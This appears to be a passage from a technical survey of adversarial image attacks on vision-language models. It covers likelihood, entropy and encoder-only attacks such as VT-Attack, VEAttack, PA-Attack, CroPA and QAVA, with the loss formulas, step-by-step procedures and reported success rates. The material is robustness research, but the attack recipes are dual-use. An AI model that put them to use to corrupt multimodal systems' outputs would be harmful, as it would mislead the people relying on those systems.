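The first measures how far the probabilities have moved from their clean values. Let p₀(w) be the probability of word w at some position in y₀ when the model sees the clean image, and p_δ(w) its probability at the same position when the model sees the altered one. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

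$$D = \sum_w p_0(w)\,\log\frac{p_0(w)}{p_\delta(w)}$$

The attacker adds up D over the positions and maximises the sum. This is closely related to sampling many captions, because with unlimited samples the average loss in the earlier formula equals the divergence plus a constant that the attacker can't change.

The second loss is the entropy of the next word, which measures the model's uncertainty:

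$$H = -\sum_w p_\delta(w)\,\log p_\delta(w)$$

Entropy is zero when one word has all the probability and largest when all words are equally likely. An entropy attack has no reference text or set of probabilities to move away from. It makes the model less certain at each position, and the attacker relies on this uncertainty to produce a wrong output.

### Where each loss starts

Before the first step, the altered image is the clean image. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 the three losses then have these gradients on the logits:

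| Loss to be maximised | "dog" | "puppy" | "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood of "dog" | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Divergence from the clean probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy | −0.23 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The entropy entries equal −p_j(log p_j + H), where H is 0.898 in this example. Both the likelihood loss and the entropy loss immediately lower "dog", but the likelihood loss raises the runner-up, "puppy", the most, while the entropy loss raises the least likely word, "cat", the most.

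The gradient of the divergence is p_δ − p₀, which is zero at the clean image because the two sets of probabilities are equal there. The divergence is also zero there, which is its minimum because it can't be negative. PGD uses the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so a search that starts at the clean image leaves it unchanged.

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) dealt with this in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, a method for training classifiers partly on images without labels. In place of a label they used the classifier's own probabilities on the clean image, and they looked for the small perturbation r that changed those probabilities most. Since the gradient is zero at the start, the growth of the divergence depends on its second derivatives. If H is now the matrix of these second derivatives, then for small r

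$$D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} H r$$

For a perturbation of fixed length, the best direction is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. To approximate it, Miyato and colleagues choose a random direction, move a very short distance along it and compute the gradient there. That gradient is roughly H times the random direction, so it points closer to that eigenvector than the random direction did. Repeating the procedure improves the estimate, but they found one round was enough in practice.

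An attacker using PGD can avoid the zero gradient in the same way, by adding random noise to the image before the first step. Suppose the noise changes the probabilities to 0.59, 0.305 and 0.105. The gradient of the divergence becomes (−0.01, 0.005, 0.005). This is much smaller than the gradient of the likelihood loss, but PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so the next step is still full size.

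The noise also affects the direction of the search, and some directions are useless. If the noise happens to raise the probability of "dog" to 0.61, the gradient points toward raising it further. At probabilities of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, the divergence is 0.90, but the model still writes "dog", with more confidence than before. If "dog" and "puppy" exchange their probabilities, the output changes but the divergence is only 0.21. Since a large divergence does not prove that the output has changed, it is sensible to run the attack from several random starting points and choose among the results by what the model writes.

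Every smooth distance from the clean state has zero gradient at the clean image, including the distances between image features that encoder-only attacks use. Zini and colleagues maximise such a distance, starting from a copy of the image with Gaussian noise of scale 10⁻⁶ added to pixel values between 0 and 1. One pixel level in an ordinary image is about 4,000 times larger. They do not give the zero gradient as their reason for adding the noise, but without the noise their attack would start with a zero gradient.

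Zhang and colleagues start from a perturbation of exactly zero. Their full attack can still change the image, because the loss that pushes the image away from its caption has a nonzero gradient at the clean image. If the loss were only the distance to the clean features, the gradient there would be zero, at least in exact arithmetic. On a computer, rounding errors can produce tiny nonzero gradients, which the sign function turns into full steps. An attack that begins this way has an unintended random start that may be hard to reproduce.

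Models that process all visual tokens are generally robust to small random noise, according to *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested LLaVA and a Qwen model on questions about pictures with added Gaussian noise of up to 16/255 and 32/255. The models became more sensitive to noise as they discarded more visual tokens to save computation. Anyone who attacks a model compressed this way should also measure the effect of noise alone, so as not to credit it to the attack.

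### What entropy attacks achieve

He and colleagues tested the entropy loss on three open models with a budget of 8/255. Their method records the entropy at each position of the clean caption and selects the 20% of positions where it is highest. The final version adds positions whose word appears in a precompiled list of words that earlier attacks often changed. PGD with momentum and a random start then raises the average entropy at the selected positions.

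The captioning test used 1,000 COCO images, and a language model judged whether each attack succeeded. The question-answering test used 1,000 samples from TextVQA. The table compares the paper's attack with standard PGD and with a version that raises the entropy at all positions. The paper reports CIDEr as a decimal, so a drop of 0.883 means about 88 points on the scale used above.

| Model | Measure | Standard PGD | Entropy, selected positions | Entropy, all positions |
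|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Caption success rate | 91.16% | 94.81% | 94.98% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CIDEr drop | 0.842 | 0.883 | 0.894 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | TextVQA accuracy | 16.65% | 5.37% | 3.64% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Caption success rate | 88.98% | 93.75% | 94.87% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | CIDEr drop | 0.793 | 0.862 | 0.885 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | TextVQA accuracy | 17.46% | 4.10% | 3.88% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Caption success rate | 90.75% | 93.12% | 93.70% |
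| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CIDEr drop | 0.834 | 0.846 | 0.853 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | TextVQA accuracy | 13.01% | 11.13% | 8.82% |

Raising uncertainty is enough to break these models, even though nothing in the loss refers to a correct or incorrect text. The comparison with PGD is harder to interpret because He and colleagues, who present PGD as a classic baseline, don't name the loss it maximises in their description of the baselines. The advantage of the entropy attacks, which is large for questions on two of the models, may therefore be due more to that loss than to entropy.

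He and colleagues argue that a few uncertain positions have an outsized influence on the rest of the text. They compare these positions to forks in a road, because the word chosen there determines what can follow. As evidence, they report that the most probable word changed much more often at the most uncertain 20% of positions than at the other 80%. This is partly to be expected, since the most probable word at an uncertain position is often only slightly more probable than the next.

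They also report that attacking around 20% of positions damaged captions the most, based on a plot of the CIDEr drop against the share of positions attacked. But in every row of their ablation table, attacking all positions did slightly more damage. The same was true of MIE, an older entropy attack that also raises the entropy of the model's internal attention weights and hidden states. On Qwen, MIE lowered TextVQA accuracy to 3.73% when it used all positions and to 5.29% when it used the top 20%. Attacking about a fifth of the positions therefore gives most of the effect, but there is no evident reason to leave out the rest when the goal is non-targeted success.

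High entropy also doesn't guarantee a different caption. If "dog" has a probability of 0.34 and two other words have 0.33 each, the entropy is nearly the highest possible for three words, but a greedy model still writes "dog". The attack seems to work anyway because the original words rarely keep such a narrow lead at every position. Once one word changes, the model predicts all the later words from a different beginning.

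### When the clean caption was already wrong

The own-output attack assumes that the model was right about the clean image. Suppose the picture shows a fox, and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.6, "fox" 0.3 and "cat" 0.1. The gradient is again (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), so the correct word, "fox", gains the most. If the attack could shift the logits by exactly this amount, "fox" would overtake "dog", with a probability of 0.441 to 0.438. The problem is worse for yes-or-no questions, because changing a wrong answer makes it correct.

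Errors in the model's own output matter little for long captions but a lot for short answers. A description of a street may contain one mistaken detail among ten correct ones, so an attack on the whole text still pushes the model mostly away from true statements. A one-word answer is either right or wrong, and models are often wrong. OpenFlamingo, for instance, scored under 18% on the unaltered VizWiz pictures, so its own output would have been a poor reference for most of those questions.

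Using the model's own output as the reference can leave little room for an attack, as BLIP-2 shows on TextVQA. Zhang and colleagues report a "success rate" on clean images of 88.8% for BLIP-2 and 51.2% for LLaVA. They define success as a correct answer becoming wrong, which cannot happen on an unaltered image, so these are presumably plain error rates. If so, BLIP-2's own answer would have been a wrong reference for about nine questions in ten, and the attack had no correct answer to change on those questions. The end-to-end attack raised BLIP-2's rate to 90.8%.

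An accidental correction affects each score differently. It raises VQA accuracy, which makes the model look more robust than it is. A judge that compares the new output with the clean one counts the correction as a success because the answer has changed. A judge that compares the output with the picture counts it as a failure, but also counts a success when the attack leaves a wrong answer in place, even though the attack didn't cause the error.

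An evaluator with ground-truth answers can deal with this in two ways. One is to attack only the questions that the model answers correctly on the clean image and report the share it then gets wrong. The other is to keep all the questions and score each one by the worse of its clean and attacked answers. The second method is valid because the perturbation budget also allows leaving the image unchanged, so an attack can never raise the worst-case score. An attacker in the field has no ground truth and can't tell a wrong clean answer from a right one, so some of the effort will go into correcting the model's mistakes.

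## Attacking the vision encoder alone

The likelihood and entropy attacks run the whole model at every step, and both depend on the text that follows one particular prompt. An encoder-only attack uses the vision encoder's feature vectors instead. It needs no caption, question or answer, and no access to the language model:

1. Run the clean image x through the vision encoder f and store the features f(x).
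2. Add a little random noise to the image, to avoid the zero gradient at the clean image.
3. Use PGD to push the features of the altered image as far as possible from the stored ones, within the budget.
4. Give the altered image to the full model with any prompt.

Attacks through the feature extractor alone predate current models. *Mimic and Fool* (Chaturvedi and Garain, 2019) attacked two captioning models and a question-answering model by searching for a second image whose features matched those of the original, so that the model would give both images the same caption or answer. The attack succeeded in 74.0% and 81.0% of cases on the captioning models and 87.1% on the question-answering model. A non-targeted attack does the opposite, changing the features while keeping the image nearly the same.

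### Two measures of distance

Lapid and Sipper (2023), in *I See Dead People*, lowered the cosine similarity between the clean and altered features, which depends only on the angle between them:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{f(x)\cdot f(x+\delta)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|f(x+\delta)\|}$$

The attack added a small penalty on the overall size of the perturbation and used the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step for each pixel value. Its target was ViT-GPT2, then the most used captioning model on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models. The test images were 1,000 Flickr30k photographs for which the model's original captions were already similar to the human ones. CLIP score measures how well a caption fits an image. At a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), the attacked captions had an average CLIP score of 0.166, compared with 0.273 for the human captions.

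Larger budgets did not steadily strengthen the attack. The attacked captions scored 0.155 at a budget of 0.1, 0.182 at 0.2 and 0.189 at 0.3. The scores for the human captions also varied between budgets, from 0.273 to 0.364, although the budget can't affect them. The four tests therefore probably used different samples, and small differences between their scores mean little. Lapid and Sipper also sent their attacked images to the copy of the model hosted by Hugging Face, and it returned the same false captions as their local copy.

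Zini and colleagues maximise the mean squared error instead:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{d}\,\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2^2$$

where d is the number of feature values. They applied this loss to Qwen2.5-VL, Granite-Vision, FastVLM and Phi-3.5-Vision, with non-targeted success rates of at least 93%.

An attack that maximizes mean squared error can change the features differently from one that minimizes cosine similarity. Suppose the clean features are (3, 4). Doubling them to (6, 8) gives a mean squared error of 12.5 but leaves the cosine similarity at 1, because the direction is the same. Changing them to (5, 0) gives a smaller mean squared error, 10, but lowers the cosine similarity to 0.6.

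*VEAttack* compared three distances on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The third was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, computed between features instead of word probabilities. COCO figures are CIDEr scores and VQAv2 figures are accuracy in per cent. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Distance | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 115.5 | 74.5 | 74.5 |
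| Euclidean | 46.9 | 39.6 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 70.0 | 34.3 | 59.4 | 33.2 |
| Cosine | 10.8 | 7.1 | 42.9 | 38.4 |

Cosine similarity worked far better than the other measures for captions. The paper calls it the best throughout, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence did more damage on VQAv2 at a perturbation budget of 4/255. According to the paper, Euclidean distance did poorly because it can grow through a few feature dimensions to which the adapter is not very sensitive. Squared error also worked for Zini and colleagues, but their smallest perturbation budget was about three times the largest one in the table.

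Cosine similarity can be misleading when features are not centred on zero. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* that this is true of some encoders. Suppose two unrelated images have features (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, because the large first value, which is common to all images, outweighs the difference in the second. If the average over many images is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. Pulfer and colleagues therefore subtract an average computed on training images before they calculate cosine similarity.

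### Class token, patch tokens and inner layers

The encoder computes a feature vector, called a patch token, for each square patch of the image. CLIP's encoder also computes a class token, a vector that summarises the whole image and that CLIP compares with captions. The class token is the natural target when attacking CLIP as a classifier, but LLaVA and similar models pass only the patch tokens to the language model. Attacking the class token affects their output only because the same pixel changes also disturb the patch tokens.

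*VEAttack* gives a theoretical argument that this side effect is small. It traces the attack's change to the class token back to the encoder layer's input, then forward to the patch tokens. For a single layer in which every token attends about equally to all the others, the patch tokens move by at most about 3/√n times as much as the class token, where n is the number of patches. With 256 patches, this limit is about 0.19.

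The 3 in this bound assumes that one of the layer's weight matrices stretches vectors by a factor of at most about 1. The paper reports a measured value of 1.23, which raises the ratio to about 0.25. Real encoders also attend far more to some patches than to others. The derivation is a reason to expect a gap between the two kinds of attack, but we can't use it to determine how large the gap is.

Experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B are better evidence. At 2/255, attacking the class token alone lowered the COCO score from 115.5 to 43.6, attacking both kinds of token lowered it to 22.0, and attacking only the patch tokens lowered it to 10.8. VQAv2 accuracy followed the same order, at 56.0%, 46.4% and 42.9%. Including the class token weakened the attack, presumably because part of the perturbation was spent on changing a vector that the language model never received.

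The attacker can also aim at earlier layers. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) compares attacks on an encoder's attention, the mechanism by which its tokens exchange information, with attacks on its final output. Attacking attention was more effective against captioning, segmentation and depth estimation, while attacking the final output was more effective against classification and image retrieval. Zini and colleagues report that they had to adapt their code to each model because some models give access to intermediate layers and others only to final features.

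### VT-Attack and its three losses

*Break the Visual Perception* combines three losses in a method called VT-Attack. Let v_i be the clean features of patch i and v′_i the altered ones, and let D be either the mean squared error or the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$L_{\text{feature}} = \sum_i D(v'_i,\, v_i)$$

$$L_{\text{relation}} = \sum_i D(v'_i,\, c_{k(i)})$$

$$L_{\text{semantics}} = \frac{1}{1+\cos(v'_{\text{cls}},\, t)}$$

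The feature loss applies the basic attack to each patch. For the relation loss, the attacker first groups the clean patch tokens into clusters, which tend to correspond to objects or regions. The centre of patch i's cluster is c_{k(i)}. Maximising the loss pushes each token away from its cluster's centre.

The relation loss covers a case that the feature loss can miss. Suppose tokens lie on a line, with a cluster centred at 0 and one token at 2. An attack that shifts this token to −2 moves it by 4 but leaves it as close to the centre as before. The language model might still associate the patch with the same object.

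The semantics loss pushes the class token v′_cls away from t, the features that CLIP's text encoder computes for a caption of the image. Mei and colleagues describe this caption as the vision-language model's own, so the full VT-Attack needs a generated caption and a text encoder, but no human-written text. Dropping the semantics loss removes the need for both the caption and the text encoder. The original experiments summed the losses with equal weight and ran 1,000 PGD steps at a budget of 8/255.

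The researchers tested the attack on Otter, an open model built on CLIP's encoder, with ten prompts for each of three tasks. They judged the outputs by hand and counted an attack as successful if the output did not fit the facts. "End-to-end" is their version of Schlarmann and Hein's attack.

| Attack | Short captions | General questions | Detailed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny random noise | 8.9% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
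| End-to-end | 81.2% | 13.7% | 17.4% |
| Semantics loss | 86.0% | 31.5% | 65.7% |
| Feature loss | 88.4% | 69.8% | 78.4% |
| Relation loss | 89.2% | 71.1% | 77.2% |
| Feature and relation losses | 89.8% | 72.3% | 80.6% |
| All three losses | 91.4% | 71.5% | 82.8% |

In the noise row, roughly one output in ten is wrong, since Otter makes mistakes without any attack. The end-to-end attack barely exceeded this baseline except on short captions, whereas the encoder attacks worked on all three tasks. Most of the "detailed questions" ask for a long description of the image. The general questions include many like "Is there a mobile phone in this image?", which a model can get right by answering "no" even when it can't recognize what the image shows. That may be one reason for the lower success rates on general questions.

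Text contributes little to the attack's success. Adding the semantics loss to the feature and relation losses raised success by 1.6 points on captions and 2.2 points on detailed questions, but lowered it by 0.8 points on general questions. The semantics loss may help more with complex images, since in the paper's tests the other two losses became less effective as images grew more complex, while the semantics loss did not.

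The attacked features don't seem to describe any coherent false scene, since models with the same encoder gave unrelated descriptions of the same altered image. Some of LLaVA's replies were little more than the word "the" and commas, so the ungrammatical output that Xu and colleagues saw in 2019 can still occur at this budget. LLaVA even failed to answer "What is artificial intelligence?" when the question came with an attacked image. The paper suggests that LLaVA's simple adapter leaves the language model more exposed to damaged features.

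### One perturbation for captions and questions

*VEAttack* minimises a single loss, the cosine similarity between the clean and altered patch tokens, with 100 steps of PGD. It uses no text, so its perturbation is the same whether the user later requests a caption or asks a question. The paper tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255. The end-to-end attacks in the table use APGD and were each optimised for one dataset. The OK-VQA figures show accuracy.

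| Perturbation made for | Score on COCO | Score on VQAv2 | Score on OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| COCO captions, end-to-end | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| VQAv2 answers, end-to-end | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| OK-VQA answers, end-to-end | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| No task, encoder only | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

An end-to-end perturbation also does some damage to tasks other than its own, but on each task the encoder attack does more damage than any perturbation made for a different task. Pulfer and colleagues propose dividing the drop from a feature attack by the drop from an attack built for the task. This ratio is 106% for COCO, 73% for VQAv2 and 84% for OK-VQA, so knowing the answer still gives the attacker a real advantage on questions. The 106% overstates the encoder attack's relative strength, because the pipeline that uses several human captions lowers the COCO score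 to 3.1.

*VEAttack* compares its loss with earlier encoder attacks as well. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the score at 2/255 before the slash and at 4/255 after it:

| Dataset | No attack | Class token, cosine | VT-Attack | Patch tokens, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 115.5 | 40.9 / 25.8 | 50.8 / 12.2 | 10.8 / 7.1 |
| Flickr30k | 77.5 | 29.9 / 19.8 | 35.1 / 12.3 | 10.7 / 6.3 |
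| TextVQA | 37.1 | 19.7 / 11.9 | 23.7 / 10.0 | 13.8 / 10.1 |
| VQAv2 | 74.5 | 54.1 / 49.7 | 53.6 / 21.4 | 42.9 / 38.4 |

The paper highlights average drops of 94.5% for captioning and 75.7% for question answering at 4/255, measured over two sizes of LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. The question-answering figure is for TextVQA, and the average drop on VQAv2 was only 45.2%.

The paper attributes the weaker result on questions to attention. When LLaVA answered VQAv2 questions, the average attention from its output tokens was 0.08 to the image and 0.47 to the user's instruction, compared with 0.10 and 0.35 for captions. The result is also weaker because a model can guess, so removing the visual information only lowers accuracy towards chance, which is around half for a yes-or-no question. A likelihood attack on the correct answers can lower accuracy further because it pushes the model away from them,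 and the multi-answer pipeline did reduce accuracy to zero on VQAv2.

VT-Attack is the exception among the encoder attacks, with 21.4% accuracy on VQAv2 at 4/255. Its perturbation may often stop LLaVA from producing a sensible answer, which could push accuracy below the level of guessing. The choice of distance may also contribute, since the Kullback–Leibler version of the patch-token attack did better than the cosine-similarity version in this case. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

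### Choosing a direction and the tokens that matter

Raising the average feature distance does not determine which direction the features move or which patches move most. Mei and colleagues found that a few patches dominated such an attack. They also found that LLaVA kept much of its performance when they masked half of the patch tokens, so many patches matter little.

Their method, PA-Attack, adds a prototype and attention weights to the cosine loss. The prototype is an average of the features of a group of similar images, and pulling the altered features towards it gives the attack a direction. Mei and colleagues compute 20 prototypes from 3,000 COCO photographs and choose the one least similar to the clean image. The attack remains non-targeted because it can succeed without making the model describe the prototype. PA-Attack also weights each patch by the class token's attention to it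 in the encoder's middle layer. After 50 steps it recalculates these weights on the altered image, then runs 100 more steps.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255, PA-Attack lowered the scores on COCO to 4.1, TextVQA to 5.1% and VQAv2 to 32.5%. Part of the gain comes from its longer run. When both attacks ran for 150 steps, the plain patch-token attack removed 77.9% of the TextVQA score and 48.8% of the VQAv2 score, while PA-Attack removed 86.3% and 56.4%. On COCO, the two attacks differed by less than two points.

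The choice of prototype seems to matter less than having a sensible direction. Pulling the features towards the average of all the guidance images removed 56.2% of the VQAv2 score, almost the same as with the farthest prototype. Pulling them towards the single most similar image reduced the effect to 33.4%, because that goal conflicts with moving away from the clean features.

### What an encoder-only run saves

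The encoder holds only 1.6% to 18% of each model's parameters, so Zini and colleagues needed much less memory to attack it alone. On Qwen2.5-VL and Granite-Vision, whose encoders hold the largest shares, backpropagating through the full model took 44–47% of the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100 graphics card (about 36 gigabytes), while backpropagating through the encoder alone took 13–16% (about 12 gigabytes).

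They give times only for Qwen2.5-VL. An encoder-only run took about 100 seconds, while a run through the full model could exceed 20 minutes without producing a successful image. Because the full-model run never succeeded, we can't use these times to calculate how much faster the encoder attack reaches the same result. He and colleagues reported a success rate of over 90% for standard PGD on a larger model of the same family, so the failure can't be general, and the settings of this run probably contributed to it.

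*VEAttack* gives a more complete comparison of running times on LLaVA-1.5-7B. For the full COCO test set, it estimates 25.5 hours for end-to-end APGD with one caption and 41.9 hours for the pipeline with several captions. With the same budget of 4/255 and 100 steps, the patch-token attack took 8.5 hours, making it about five times faster than the pipeline. The eightfold speedup claimed in the paper is based on a 5.3-hour run with 50 steps and a budget of 8/255.

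The same paper also extended the feature loss through the language model, so that the attack disturbed the hidden states there too. The running time on its COCO sample rose from 52 minutes to over three hours, and the score at 4/255 went from 7.1 to 7.3. That score fell from 6.3 to 5.4 on Flickr30k. Access to the language model therefore adds little if the attacker uses it only to measure another distance. The end-to-end pipeline is more likely stronger because of the text it pushes the model away from.

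### When the features move but the answer doesn't

Distance in feature space is only a proxy for a change in meaning. Features encode properties such as colour, texture and position, and an attack can change some of these without changing the one a question depends on. *VEAttack* gives an example in which LLaVA still correctly named the brand of a monitor in an attacked photograph. The effect on captions also levelled off at a budget of about 8/255. Because the loss contains no text, the attacker has to run the full model at least once to find out whether the output has changed.

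The adapter might also discard part of the change. *VEAttack* offers a guarantee against this for adapters that consist of a single matrix W. If the features change by Δz, then

$$\|\Delta z\,W\| \ge \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta z\|$$

where σ_min, the smallest singular value, is the least factor by which W can scale a vector. The paper measured about 0.597 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so at least 60% of any change in the features would reach the language model. However, the adapter of LLaVA-1.5 has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them, which the proof doesn't cover. Even where the guarantee holds, it concerns only the size of the change, and a large change can still be one that the language model ignores.

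No such guarantee exists for adapters that reduce the number of tokens. Gemma 3 averages the features of 16 neighbouring patches into one visual token. If the attack moves eight of these features in one direction and the other eight equally far in the opposite direction, the average stays the same. An attacker who also has the adapter's weights can avoid this by measuring the distance after the adapter. In practice, compression has offered little protection so far. BLIP-2's adapter extracts a small set of features from the patch tokens, but VT-Attack without its semantics loss still lowered the CLIP score of BLIP-2's captions from 30.44 to 20.41 (on a scale 100 times that of Lapid and Sipper).

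The most restrictive condition is that the attacker needs the right encoder. Perturbations that *VEAttack* computed on CLIP at 16/255 lowered MiniGPT-4's COCO score from 96.7 to 55.2, although MiniGPT-4 has a different encoder. The score of mPLUG-Owl2, whose developers trained its encoder further, fell only from 132.3 to 124.9. The score of Qwen-VL, which uses a much larger version of CLIP, fell from 138.5 to 131.2, so even an encoder from the same family may not be close enough.

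## Attacking answers when the question is unknown

Encoder-only attacks need no question, but they did less damage to answers than to captions. Likelihood attacks can lower accuracy further, but they need a question, and someone who posts an altered image rarely knows what others will ask about it. Answers are also shorter than captions, so an attacker has fewer words to change. A yes-or-no question has only two plausible answers, one of which is usually right.

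### Why one question is not enough

A likelihood attack changes the features that one particular answer depends on. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is the dog brown?" whenever one feature is above zero, and "yes" to "Is the dog lying down?" whenever a second feature is above zero. Suppose also that the features are 2 and 3 in the clean image, and that the perturbation budget lets the attacker lower them by 4 in total. An attack on the first question alone lowers the first feature to −2, which flips that answer and leaves the second one correct. Even an attacker who had foreseen both questions couldn't flip both answers, because that would require lowering the features by more than 5 in total.

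Real questions overlap more than this, since the model answers all of them from the same image. A perturbation fitted to one question therefore tends to damage other answers too, but not reliably. *QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a picture of a girl, attacked using the question "Did she get married?" The model gets that answer wrong but still correctly counts the frisbees and names the colour of the hat.

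Just rewording the question may be enough to escape the attack. The defence in *PDA* (2026) asks an attacked model several paraphrases of a question, along with simpler sub-questions. In the paper's VQAv2 examples, most replies still support the right answer. These examples illustrate the defence working, so we can't use them to estimate how often it works.

### VLATTACK and CroPA

Two earlier methods each contributed something to question independence. Yin, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *VLATTACK*, wanted to attack models that other people had fine-tuned for various tasks, using only the public model from which those people had started. A loss based on answers would not carry over between tasks, so they used features. In the notation used here, the image part of their attack is

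$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{b,i} \cos\big(f_{b,i}(x),\, f_{b,i}(x+\delta)\big) + \sum_{b,i} \cos\big(g_{b,i}(x,q),\, g_{b,i}(x+\delta,q)\big)$$

where f_{b,i} is the i-th feature vector in block b of the image encoder, and g_{b,i} is its counterpart in the part of the model that processes the image and the question q together. The loss contains no answer, but its second term still contains the question.

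On VQAv2, the image attack alone succeeded in 25% to 65% of cases on four models of an older design, 7 to 15 points more than the best earlier feature attack on each. The full method also replaces words in the question when changing the image isn't enough. This raised success to between 49% and 79%, but someone who only posts an image can't change the question.

A check with human raters suggests that these rates are too high, because many of the changed answers were apparently still acceptable. The full method had a success rate of 78% on the ViLT model. But when Yin and colleagues showed crowdworkers 650 of the resulting answers with the original images and questions, the workers rated only 287 (44%) "definitely wrong" and 307 "definitely correct".

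Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, made success across prompts the explicit goal. Their non-targeted objective uses an own-output reference for each of k prompts:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} -\log p\big(y_0^{(i)} \mid x+\delta,\, q_i\big)$$

Here y₀⁽ⁱ⁾ is the model's reply to prompt q_i on the clean image. CroPA perturbs both the image and the vectors that represent the prompt's words. At each step, the attack draws one prompt and changes the image to make the clean reply less likely. At regular intervals, it also changes the prompt vectors to make the clean reply more likely. The image perturbation then has to work even with prompt vectors that counteract it, including some that no written sentence could produce. After the optimization, the attacker discards the prompt perturbations and keeps only the perturbed image.

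The main experiments were targeted attacks meant to make OpenFlamingo reply "unknown" to every prompt at a budget of 16/255. The table gives the share of replies that matched this word exactly.

| Prompts used in the attack | Questions that suit any image | Questions about the particular image | Captioning | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24% | 39% | 5% | 22% |
| Ten | 67% | 86% | 31% | 62% |
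| Ten, with CroPA | 92% | 98% | 34% | 74% |

Using several prompts instead of one brought most of the benefit, and using more than ten added little. Non-targeted attacks should depend less on the prompt because any wrong answer will do, so the gaps in the table probably overstate the problem for them.

Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, reproduced the main findings but reported that attacking just 50 images took more than six hours on a graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. Targeted attacks still sample prompts. *VisInject* (2026), for example, draws one of 60 questions at random at each of 2,000 PGD steps.

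### QAVA

QAVA combines a feature loss with sampled questions. It attacks the output of the Q-Former, an adapter that condenses the vision encoder's features into a small set of vectors. In InstructBLIP, the main model in the experiments, the Q-Former reduces 257 vectors to 32, and the question influences which information it extracts. The attack works as follows:

1. Draw N questions at random from the 214,354 in the VQAv2 validation set. They need not have anything to do with the image.
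2. Run the clean image through the vision encoder f and, with each question q_j, through the Q-Former Q. Store the outputs.
3. Add random noise to the image and use PGD to push the new outputs away from the stored ones:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{d}\,\big\|Q(f(x+\delta),q_j)-Q(f(x),q_j)\big\|_2^2$$

where d is the number of values in the Q-Former's output.

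4. Discard the sampled questions and give the altered image to the full model with whatever the user asks.

The loss uses neither a ground-truth answer nor the model's own answer. The attacker needs the weights of the encoder and the Q-Former but never runs the language model, so this is a grey-box attack.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested the attack on 32 images with 50 questions each, using 20 PGD steps at 8/255. They compared it with an end-to-end attack. For random questions, the end-to-end attack uses the model's own replies as references. A model will usually answer even an irrelevant question, such as "What type of pizza is that?" for a picture without pizza. The table shows InstructBLIP's accuracy on the test questions.

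| Attack | Questions used in the attack | VQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 78.00% |
| End-to-end | 1 random | 62.81% |
| End-to-end | 1 known | 57.07% |
| End-to-end | 25 random | 54.53% |
| End-to-end | all 50 test questions | 42.41% |
| QAVA | 1 random | 45.70% |
| QAVA | 10 random | 44.85% |
| QAVA | all 50 test questions | 44.41% |

When the attacker doesn't know the questions, the end-to-end attack is about 12 points less effective, even with 25 random questions. QAVA loses less than half a point, which is within the variation between runs. With ten random questions, QAVA came within 2.5 points of the end-to-end attack on all 50 test questions, using 5% of the time (387 seconds against 7,788) and about a fifth of the memory.

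The sample is small and unusual, since only about 50 images in the validation set have 50 or more questions. A second test on VizWiz, with 8,000 images and one question each, supports the result. An end-to-end attack given the exact question lowered accuracy from 33.08% to 10.48%, and QAVA lowered it to 10.69% without access to the question.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for why irrelevant questions work. The questions may matter little because the Q-Former extracts its vectors from the same encoder features whatever the question, so an attack that distorts those features enough would change its output for nearly any question. This would explain why one random question was almost as good as ten, and why questions another model generated for the image gave no clear advantage. The number of questions mattered more for a version of InstructBLIP with a different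 language model, FlanT5-XL, where accuracy fell to 41.54% with one question and 34.31% with ten.

LLaVA's adapter never receives the question, so every sampled question would give the same loss and QAVA would reduce to an ordinary feature attack. VT-Attack's encoder losses, which use no question, worked on both general and detailed questions.

With the same perturbation budget, QAVA's effect varied widely by answer type. Using ten random questions, it lowered accuracy from 66.98% to 22.11% on open questions and from 69.68% to 43.25% on questions about numbers, but only from 94.29% to 73.83% on yes-or-no questions.

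### The arithmetic of yes and no

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. The table shows what three kinds of attack would do if each succeeded completely.

| Attack | Correct among the 80 | Correct among the 20 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips each of the model's own answers | 0 | 20 | 20% |
| Pushes each answer away from the ground truth | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Removes the visual information, so that the model guesses at random | 40 | 10 | 50% |

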